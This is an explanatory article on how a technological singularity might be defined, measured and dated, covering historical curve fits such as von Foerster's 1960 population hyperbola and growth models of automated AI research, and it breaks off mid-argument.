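# Measuring a technological singularity and predicting its date

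## What a singularity is and what dating one would require

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change accelerates beyond any ordinary rate, in most accounts because machines have taken over improving machines. The term comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. Its use for human history goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in the history of the human race.

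Several writers have since predicted a date for the singularity. The best known is 2045, predicted by the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Evidence can support such a date only if "singularity" refers to something measurable, and people use the word for several things that could happen at different times.

### Three meanings

In the strictest sense, a singularity is a feature of a mathematical model. Some growth equations have a finite-time singularity, meaning that a quantity grows ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a definite time, the blow-up date, written t*. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure anybody in the field does; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality some time before t*. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares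 this to theories of gravity, whose infinities show physicists where the theory stops applying. Something the equations leave out must therefore take over before t*, and the equations don't show what it will be.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good's argument includes no growth law and no infinity. His description would still fit if the gains shrank with each new machine and levelled off well above human ability. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

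In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a limit on foresight, "a point where our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not imagine. He thought greater-than-human intelligence would cause the singularity, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge gave no equations, but the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) later supplied some in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starting from the assumption that each added unit of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially.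 If computers add all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, the model has a blow-up date, when computer speed becomes infinite.

Vinge's wall could still arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a case in which machine ability rises by the same amount every year and at some point crosses the human level. If people notice differences in intelligence mainly near their own level, they would see little change for a long time and then a sudden jump. Because machine ability would have risen at a constant pace throughout, a test for acceleration would not detect any.

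### Nine definitions, and what could bear on them

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and noted that many authors mix them. He reports that some critics would rather drop the word. The table lists the nine meanings with the proponents he names, and adds a quantity that might be relevant to each.

| Meaning | Proponents | What one could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth of technology | Kurzweil, John Smart | Growth rates of technologies or output |
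| Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools | Flake | Speed of research with and without new tools |
| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make still smarter ones | Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI's share of AI research, and the pace of that research |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | Performance against human experts |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge | Nothing directly |
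| Phase transition to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | No agreed quantity |
| Complexity disaster: rising returns bring instability and a crisis | Sornette, West | Growth and oscillations in population, output and prices |
| Inflexion point: growth passes from speeding up to slowing down | Extropian FAQ, Modis | The year in which yearly gains peak |
| Infinite progress in finite time | Few, if any | Fit of a curve with a blow-up date |

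Long historical series can inform only some of these. Sandberg points out that fitting a curve to past population or inventions presupposes that the singularity grows out of a large process already under way. He concludes that such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. The feedback in an intelligence explosion begins when machines start to do the design work, so a record that ends before then does not include it. Records from AI research do not have this defect, at least from the time when AI systems began to contribute.

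The prediction horizon is even harder to measure, because forecasts fail for many reasons and a run of bad ones would not show that the future had become unknowable. Vinge listed two symptoms of an approaching singularity: automation would reach higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He put the lead time for such ideas at about eighteen months, down from decades, but admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He also said that it would count against his prediction if hardware performance levelled off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the complexity of design. These signs are observable, but most of them would accompany any period of rapid technical change.

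### Growth types and doubling times

The difference between fast growth and growth with a blow-up date is easiest to see in how long a quantity takes to double. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If computing power kept doubling every twelve months, it would still be finite on every date. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, so its doubling time must shrink towards zero. Hyperbolic growth is a special case with the formula C/(t* − t)^k, where C and k are constants and t* is the blow-up date. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took.

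Suppose the first doubling of a quantity takes 12 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The second then takes 10.8 months, the third 9.72, and so on. The sum of this endless series is finite. It equals the first term divided by one minus the ratio, or 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The first ten, which multiply the quantity about a thousandfold, take 78 of the 120 months, and all the rest take the remaining 42.

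| Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Second doubling (months) | Third doubling (months) | Blow-up date (months from start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.8 | 9.7 | 120 |
| 95% | 11.4 | 10.8 | 240 |
| 99% | 11.9 | 11.8 | 1,200 |
| 100% (exponential) | 12 | 12 | never |

By the third doubling, the curve that ends in ten years and the one that ends in twenty differ by about a month. Ord retells a steeper version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used in 1985. If AI did the work of improving computers, each doubling of computer speed would double the speed of the AI researchers and so halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the doubling times would be 2 + 1 + ½ + … years, which add up to four years.

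Shrinking doubling times do not by themselves imply a date on which a quantity becomes infinite. Suppose the first doubling again takes 12 months, but the second takes 12/2, the third 12/3 and the fourth 12/4. At first, this quantity grows much faster than the 90% curve. After 60 months it has doubled 82 times, compared with six for the 90% curve. Yet the sum 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + … grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. It grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. Ord gives a milder example, in which a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This looks explosive, but there would still be no singularity if the pattern continued.

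Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that people now use "Singularity" more loosely, for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, although only hyperbolic growth leads to a real one. Their condition is slightly too narrow, since Ord shows that some non-hyperbolic curves also reach infinity in finite time. Genewein and colleagues add that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow growth long before the blow-up date and bend the curve into an S.

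### Why 2045 is a threshold

Kurzweil's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He writes that growth will look almost vertical, but that in strict mathematical terms the rates "will still be finite". His date therefore does not mark a mathematical singularity, although many readers take it for one. He describes the growth of computing as doubly exponential and holds that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. By his reckoning, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

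According to *Singularity as phase transition* (2011), Kurzweil derives formulas in the appendix of his book that could grow hyperbolically, but dismisses them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter. In an exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil argued that the value of a network to each of its n users rises only with the logarithm of n, so the total value rises as n log n. A quantity n whose growth rate is proportional to n log n grows doubly exponentially, but does not become infinite at any finite date. Sandberg is unconvinced by the model behind this argument, because it lets computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, as if new knowledge did not enlarge the economy that pays for them. He observes that with any such feedback, the equations would have a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's finite outcome therefore depends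 on assuming there is no such feedback, and data on past computing power cannot settle whether that is true.

Kurzweil's date depends on the threshold he chose. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, he ruled out the early 2030s because intelligence would not yet have expanded enough, and placed the singularity in the 2040s, when the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The publisher's text for his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, links 2045 to a millionfold enhancement of human intelligence through a direct connection between brains and AI. Both thresholds are finite and a matter of choice. If capacity doubles every year, a millionfold threshold is reached ten years earlier than a billionfold one.

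### Finite stand-ins

Nobody will observe an infinite quantity, so an empirical test has to look for something finite. One candidate is a tenfold acceleration of AI progress. In Ord's version, each calendar year would bring what human researchers alone would have achieved in a decade. This could happen without any change in the shape of the curve, and he thinks the speed alone would bring many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion. The acceleration would be hard to measure, because an observer would have to know how fast AI would have improved without AI's help and separate that help from the effects of larger budgets and more computing power.

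Economic growth is a second stand-in, which statistical offices already measure. The economist Robin Hanson, whose models Sandberg reviews, found that machine intelligence able to replace human workers would raise annual growth at least tenfold, with doubling times in months. A tenfold rise in growth and a doubling time in months are quite different thresholds. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% a year it still needs 2.6 years. Doubling within twelve months takes growth of 100%. Anyone who proposes "explosive growth" as a test therefore has to state the rate and how long it must last.

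Crossing a threshold of this kind would be momentous, and the crossing can be dated and checked, but it would not prove that the world was heading for a mathematical singularity. In the examples above, the 90% curve reaches a doubling time of 1.2 months, a tenth of its starting value, at about month 108, a year before its blow-up date. The doubly exponential curve reaches the same doubling time at month 34 but has no blow-up date.

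### What a date would need

Dating a singularity requires a quantity to measure. Population and economic output have natural units, so the meaning of a doubling is clear, but researchers have not agreed on a unit for intelligence. Ord also points out that a quantity and its logarithm describe the same history, and that the logarithm rises in a straight line when the quantity rises exponentially. Whether growth is super-exponential can therefore depend on the scale. Switching to logarithms does not change a blow-up date, because the logarithm of an unbounded quantity is also unbounded, but a blow-up date for a narrow skill need not apply to a broader measure of ability.

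Noisy data may not distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential, a doubly exponential curve or the lower half of an S-curve, because all four can stay close together for years. An error of one month in a single doubling time is enough to confuse a date ten years away with one twenty years away. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one assumes the form of the curve beforehand.

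If the model is right, estimates of t* made in successive years, as new data arrive, should settle around the same date with a narrowing margin. The hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 failed this check, because population departed from it within about a decade. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045 since 2005, and he reaffirmed it in an interview with Science Friday about his later book. But repeating a forecast is different from getting the same date each time it is estimated from new data.

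## Dates fitted to historical population and output

In 1960, von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to world population, and the curve goes to infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and theirs is the only singularity forecast with a complete record. Later authors applied similar methods to economic output, stock prices, evolutionary milestones and measures of AI, and most of their predicted dates lie between 2027 and 2080.

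### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows population growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that humans are an exception because they can communicate and form coalitions against hunger, disease and other hazards. More people would then mean better cooperation and faster growth. In the paper's equation, the growth rate rises with the number of people, and the solution is a hyperbola.

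For data they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding any that seemed merely to repeat another. They then used the method of least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

N = K/(t* − t)^k, with K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.990 and t* = 2026.87,

where N is the population in year t. One year before t*, the formula gives a population of K, or 179 billion. Because k is almost exactly 1, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

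The margin of error on t* was 5.5 years, too wide to identify a particular day. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes the exercise as at least partly tongue-in-cheek. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, says that von Foerster had trained as a magician. MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster defended the article with a straight face against critical letters and never wrote about human demography again.

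The article did make a serious claim about precision, however. It calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. It put its own error at about ten years, because it had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last observation. That 4% is short in calendar time, but a hyperbola doubles infinitely many times within it, whereas world population had doubled little more than three times in the two thousand years before 1960.

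### What population did

The table applies the formula to the middle of three later years and compares the results with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations (billions) | Formula relative to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |

For the first three decades, the hyperbolic formula erred on the low side. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*: the mathematician James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Both found population at or above the level the formula predicted. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus, found that the formula consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and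 1970s.

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the end of this success to about 1993. The arithmetic supports that date, since the formula gives 5.6 billion people for the middle of 1993, matching the United Nations figure. But growth had left the predicted path much earlier. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) list 1960, 1974, 1987 and 1999 as the years in which population reached three, four, five and six billion. The average growth rate in each interval can be calculated from these years and compared with the formula's.

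| Interval | Actual growth per year | Growth per year in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987–1999 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

In the second interval, population was already growing too slowly to match the hyperbola, and it stayed above the curve only because of its earlier lead. The acceleration that the forecast depended on had ended more than a decade before Umpleby published his note in 1987. Checking growth rates would have revealed this well before checking population totals did.

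In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak of population growth in the early 1960s, almost exactly when the 1960 prediction appeared. Johansen and Sornette put it at 1970. In the same Popular Science article, the economic demographer Dean Spears explains why the acceleration could not last. Population had grown faster mainly because fewer children died, and death rates can only fall so far. Once most children survive, families tend to have fewer of them. Education, paid work and contraception also gave women more control over how many children they had.

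Von Foerster's formula could not show any of this because it combines births and deaths in a single growth rate. By 2020, it required population growth of about 15% a year. Even with no deaths, that would have taken nearly three times the highest birth rates on record. The last part of the curve was therefore always biologically impossible, and Spears says population experts knew this in 1960.

The authors wanted the forecast to fail. They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half. Nobody built one, but SciTechDaily reports that the global birth rate is now slightly under half of what it was in 1960. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the forecast date. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes a "Doomsday Conference" held that day in Vienna.

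### Later fits and their dates

Other authors have since fitted similar curves for different purposes. Two economists wanted to explain long-run growth: Michael Kremer in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and David Roodman in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Johansen and Sornette looked for signs of a coming change of regime. Yakovenko compared von Foerster's curve with later data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). Korotayev fitted a curve to the timing of major events since the origin of the galaxy in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018).

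| Work | Data | Method | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Population, 1 million BCE to 1990 | Growth rate compared with population size | None given |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, year 0 to 1998 | Power law with a free date | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, world output, stock indices | Power law with oscillations | 2052 ± 10 |
| Korotayev | Two lists of evolutionary and historical milestones | Hyperbola fitted to the rate of events | 2029 and 2027 |
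| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Growth equation with random shocks | 2047 (median) |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2023 | Hyperbola rounded off into a peak | 2030 |

Kremer's work supports the mechanism behind hyperbolic growth more than it supports any particular date. He found that over most of history, population grew faster when it was larger, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other around 10,000 BCE. By 1500, the larger regions had denser populations and better technology. In his model, however, population growth slows once incomes are high enough, so population stops following the hyperbola before the blow-up date.

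Johansen and Sornette had forty more years of data than von Foerster but were less certain of the date, because the date and the exponent of the curve can compensate for each other. They fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three curves captured the acceleration, but later dates fitted recent times better and the distant past worse. When they left the date free, the fitted date was 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P index. They warn that the errors of many such solutions differ by only a few per cent.

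Johansen and Sornette's headline date of 2052 comes from a formula that adds oscillations which speed up as the date approaches. They argue that much of the variation around the trend is real, so modelling it helps to determine the date. But extra constants improve almost any fit, and their margin of ten years excludes 2078, the date that the same population data gave without oscillations. They also stress that population and the economy point to the same date. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because most historical estimates of world output are population figures multiplied by a rough guess at income per head, so the two series are largely the same data.

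Roodman instead modeled the noise as random shocks that push growth up or down and whose effects accumulate, so each run gives a different future. The model produces a spread of blow-up dates with a median of 2047. This expresses uncertainty more honestly than a single curve with a margin of error, but it also makes the model harder to refute, since decades of disappointing growth may count as bad luck. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, and he did not offer 2047 as a forecast.

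### How the starting year changes the date

Yakovenko used population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and concluded that no single hyperbola describes them. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE and then accelerated slowly. The curve he fitted to the data up to 1700 has a blow-up date of 3130. Around 1693 the absolute speed of growth quadrupled, and population began to follow a second curve with a blow-up date of 2030. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

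This contradicts von Foerster's claim about Elizabeth I. With Yakovenko's data and formula, her prediction would have missed 2026 by eleven centuries, ten times the error that von Foerster and colleagues allowed. The population figures available in her lifetime showed no sign of the later acceleration. According to Nautilus, Birchenall makes the same point with an earlier observer. Someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic population growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

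Yakovenko places the departure from the second hyperbola after 2000, but his constants give about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when the world had a little over 6 billion, which suggests an earlier departure. To keep the population finite, he rounds off the curve so that it peaks at t* and then declines as a mirror image of its rise. The fitted curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

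Popular Science reports a world population of 8.3 billion for October 2026, which already exceeds the predicted maximum more than three years before the predicted peak. Yakovenko uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations, but the difference is probably too small to explain the excess. According to Nautilus, the United Nations expects about 10 billion people in 2100. Yakovenko's curve appears to fit past data well, as von Foerster's did in 1960, but in both cases the problem is the extrapolation beyond the data.

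### Counting milestones

Kurzweil supported his argument for accelerating change with a chart of major events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. The events came closer and closer together. He took the list from the forecaster Theodore Modis, and described the pattern as exponential. Korotayev shows that it is in fact hyperbolic. He divided one by the number of years between each event and the next, which gives a rate of events per year, and found that this rate closely follows

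2.054/(2029 − t).

Korotayev then repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and obtained a blow-up date of 2027. Modis and Panov had worked independently and shared no sources. Modis's list has 27 events and Panov's has 20, and the two lists contain quite different events for long stretches of prehistory. Korotayev considers it remarkable that the two equations are nearly identical. He concludes that evolution on Earth has followed a simple law for billions of years.

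The pattern could also come from the way people compile lists of events. Suppose each event in a list is half as old as the one before (8 billion years, 4 billion, 2 billion and so on). The gap after each event is then half its age, so the rate of events is 2 divided by the age. This is almost exactly Korotayev's equation, except that the blow-up date is the year the list was compiled. In Modis's list, each event is on average 0.44 times as old as the one before. People know more about recent history and divide it more finely, so they can easily produce such lists without any law of evolution. A similar list compiled in 1900 would have had its blow-up date soon after 1900.

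Korotayev's fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. But the events span nine orders of magnitude in age, and moving the blow-up date by thirty years makes no visible difference to the gap between the first mammals and the first flowering plants. Only the last few events can determine the date, and their importance is the hardest to judge.

One can accept the law without expecting an explosion. Korotayev himself interprets the date, around 2029, as an inflection point after which global development will gradually slow down. He sees no reason to expect technology to accelerate by many orders of magnitude around then.

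### One curve or several phases

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) offered a rival description, in which the world economy has gone through three phases, each with a constant doubling time. The doubling time was about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The economy has never doubled every 6.3 years for long, because in his model industry had not yet fully taken over. Growth speeds up when one phase replaces another, but no phase has a date at which output becomes infinite.

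In Hanson's model, each phase grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Another transition of this size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought that his data "weakly" suggested such a phase within the next century. He was right to be cautious, because three phases provide only two transitions to generalise from. A hyperbolic trend would give some warning, because growth rates would climb towards the blow-up date, but in Hanson's model growth can look steady until shortly before a new phase begins.

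Hanson relied on the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, as did Johansen and Sornette, and both papers reported a good fit for their preferred curves. Choosing between the curves would require good data from before 1700, and Ben Garfinkel (2020) argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the available data are not good enough. Nobody counted the world's population in antiquity, so modern tables rest on scattered records, archaeological remains and a good deal of guesswork. A smooth curve fitted to such a table may partly reproduce its compilers' assumptions. In Garfinkel's view, the evidence is just as compatible with slow, fairly constant growth until the Industrial Revolution.

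Estimates of early population differ enough to affect whether growth appears to accelerate. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, and since it fitted his data to within about 7%, the early estimates he used must have been of that order. Johansen and Sornette put the figure at about 300 million and report that the next doubling took more than 1,600 years, a growth rate of about 0.04% a year. Yakovenko's data begin with 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE, and growth from there to 300 million also averages about 0.04% a year. On these numbers, population grew no faster in the sixteen centuries after Christ than in the ten millennia before. A lower figure for the time of Christ would restore some acceleration.

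Defenders of the hyperbola reply that errors of this size hardly matter over the longest spans, because farming populations grew far faster than hunters and gatherers did, and industrial ones faster still, whichever table one uses. This is convincing, but growth also speeds up from each of Hanson's phases to the next. Another defense, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that the Industrial Revolution was not a break, because growth was already accelerating and total output stayed close to the same hyperbola throughout.

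Yakovenko's break around 1693 counts against a single smooth curve. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) reaches a similar date by a different method. It assumes that human history required six very unlikely steps and uses a statistical test to date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700. Because this result depends on the number of steps assumed, it adds only a little support. On balance, there is strong evidence for acceleration over ten thousand years but only weak evidence that it followed the single smooth curve needed to calculate a blow-up date.

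### How a fitting procedure makes a date

Fits of this kind can produce a date even when the data contain no sign of one. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post, shows how. Pedersen took five measures related to AI and fitted a hyperbola to each:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys
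- the intervals between major model releases
- the share of code written by AI, from the coding assistant Copilot
- the number of preprints about "emergent" behaviour in AI

He first looked for the single blow-up date that best fit all five, but there was none. The fit kept improving as he moved the date later, so the computer returned the latest date in the search range, and a different limit would have produced a different date.

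This is because a hyperbola looks almost straight when its blow-up date is far off. The table compares five years of data from a perfect hyperbola with a straight line drawn between the first and last points. It shows the gap between the two halfway through the period, as a share of the total rise.

| Blow-up date (years after the first data point) | Gap between curve and line |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
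| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If the measurements are off by a few per cent, nobody can tell a blow-up fifty years away from one a thousand years away, or from no blow-up at all. For a series that rises in a straight line, the best-fitting date will be the most distant one available.

Pedersen therefore examined each series separately and kept only those that fit best at a finite date. Only the count of preprints about emergence met this test. It gave a Tuesday in 2034, with a countdown in milliseconds. Removing this series returned the date to the edge of the search range, while removing any other changed nothing. The Copilot series had only two data points, and a hyperbola with two adjustable constants fits any two points exactly. After a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

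Pedersen calls this more honest than averaging all five series, and it does show which one determines the date. But the rule "No peak, no signal, no vote!" discards every series that is evidence against a singularity. Random errors will bend a straight series slightly upwards about half of the time, and any upward bend produces a peak somewhere if the search goes far enough. With five independent straight series, the chance of at least one peak is therefore about 97%. The preprint count may well bend more than chance would explain, but his confidence interval for it does not account for how he selected the series.

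The selected series also measures the wrong thing, because a growing number of papers about emergence reflects researchers' interest, as Pedersen points out. He suggests that human excitement is accelerating while the machines improve at a constant rate, but that constant rate does not follow from his data. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could never have followed a hyperbola for long. For tokens per dollar, he fitted the logarithm, so the straight line he found means exponential growth.

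## When feedback makes growth run to infinity in finite time

A curve fitted to past data gives a date without explaining why growth should accelerate. Growth theorists start from a mechanism, write it as an equation and check whether the equation has a finite-time singularity. For AI, the mechanism is the one Good described, in which better machines design still better ones. Most recent models of this process use an equation that economists developed to describe human research.

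### From research to a growth equation

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how fast research improves technology:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the level of technology, E is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research labour. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. According to Ord, λ is normally at or below 1 in this kind of model, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

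Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·E^λ/A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same and β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. Technology can keep growing exponentially only if the research workforce also grows exponentially, and A then grows r = λ/β times as fast as E. Modellers therefore use historical data to estimate r. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, the conventional model predicts an explosion once AI does the research.

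For the feedback loop to close, AI has to supply the research labour. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assume that AI has fully automated the research, and let A stand for the quality of AI software. If better software halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA. Chan and colleagues assume the same proportion when software becomes more capable instead of more efficient, though they call this potentially questionable. Ord points out that if A measures only efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour and leaves out intelligence. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

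Putting E = kA into Jones's equation, and letting c absorb the constant k, gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β.

The growth rate is now c·A^ε. If ε is negative, it falls as software improves, and if ε is zero, it stays constant and growth is exponential. If ε is positive, which is the same as r being above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. (Ord's exponent, which he calls r, equals 1 + ε.)

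The blow-up date follows from a small trick. When A grows according to this equation, the quantity A^(−ε) falls at the constant rate ε·c. It starts at A0^(−ε), where A0 is the initial software quality, and moves in a straight line towards zero. A is infinite when it gets there, at

t* = 1/(ε·c·A0^ε).

The initial growth rate is c·A0^ε, so t* is one divided by the product of ε and that rate. The ratio r determines whether a blow-up occurs, but its date depends on the difference ε and on how fast software is improving at the start.

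### The date in a worked example

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of uncertain estimates for three subfields of AI. These values give ε = 0.39 and r of about 1.39. They start from an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, of the time the previous one took. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, software improves more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

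Chan and colleagues stop there, but the sum can continue for ever, as in the earlier examples of shrinking doubling times. The infinite sum is 4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19.00 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same inputs can also give 16.65 months, because "a doubling time of 4.5 months" has more than one meaning. It may describe the initial growth rate, at which A would double in 4.5 months if growth did not accelerate. Because growth does accelerate, the first doubling then takes only 3.94 months. If instead the first doubling really takes 4.5 months, the initial growth rate must be lower, and the blow-up comes at 19.00 months.

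| Growth rate, relative to the start | Software quality, relative to the start | Month, if 4.5 months describes the initial growth rate | Month, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 times | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| 10 times | 370 times | 15.0 | 17.1 |
| 100 times | 134,000 times | 16.5 | 18.8 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 16.65 | 19.00 |

In this model the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before t*. Growth therefore becomes ten times faster when nine-tenths of the time to t* has passed, whatever the value of ε. Forecasters can predict this finite milestone instead of the infinity, but it is no easier to date.

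Chan and colleagues predict the tenfold acceleration if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck emerges. They don't expect progress to become infinite. They write that the models break down in the limit, where infinite labour would yield infinite progress, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

The exponent ε is a small difference between two larger numbers, so modest errors in either can change the predicted date a lot. If λ were 10% lower, the date would move from 16.65 months to 26. If it were 28% lower, the model would have no singularity. A λ of 1.40 is also odd for a model of this family, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, as if they helped one another more than they got in one another's way. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 lowers β to 0.72. The model would still have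 a singularity, but in about 23 months instead of 17.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Jones's equation uses powers of A because they are convenient. Ord asks what happens if the speed of improvement depends on A in some other way, so that dA/dt = f(A) for any positive function f. The time needed for a small gain dA is then dA/f(A), and adding up these times all the way from A0 to infinity gives the blow-up date:

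t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to ∞.

The model has a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For f(A) = c·A^(1+ε), the integral is finite whenever ε is above zero, and evaluating it gives the formula above.

Growth is super-exponential whenever f(A)/A rises without limit. If f(A) is a power of A, this condition also makes the integral of 1/f(A) finite, but for other functions it may not. Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A·log A, the equation behind Kurzweil's argument about networks. The growth rate, log A, has no upper limit, yet the integral is infinite. An equation of this form could also arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with log A because they learn a little from one another.

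The borderline between the two kinds of growth lies far outside anything one could observe. Growth at a rate of A^1.01 leads to a singularity, while growth at a rate of A·log A does not, even though A·log A is larger at every level from A = 3 up to about 10^281, where A^1.01 overtakes it.

Economists would call A·log A a knife-edge case, because any small extra drag on research pushes growth below it. Ord agrees that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow when feedback is instantaneous. It becomes much wider once each round of improvement takes time.

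### The time each round takes

In an equation such as dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε), every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, someone has to design, train, test and deploy a new system before it can help with research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. It ranges from decades for a new method of making chips to seconds for a change to the scaffold, the software that manages a model's prompts and tools.

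If the generation time is fixed, there can be no singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each round adds a finite amount, however large. With f(A) = A², a continuous equation reaches infinity in finite time, but a process that adds A² once per round only grows doubly exponentially. With f(A) = e^A, the per-round process grows as a tower of exponentials that gains a level every round, but it is still finite at every date.

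For a process with separate rounds, Ord proves that there is a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

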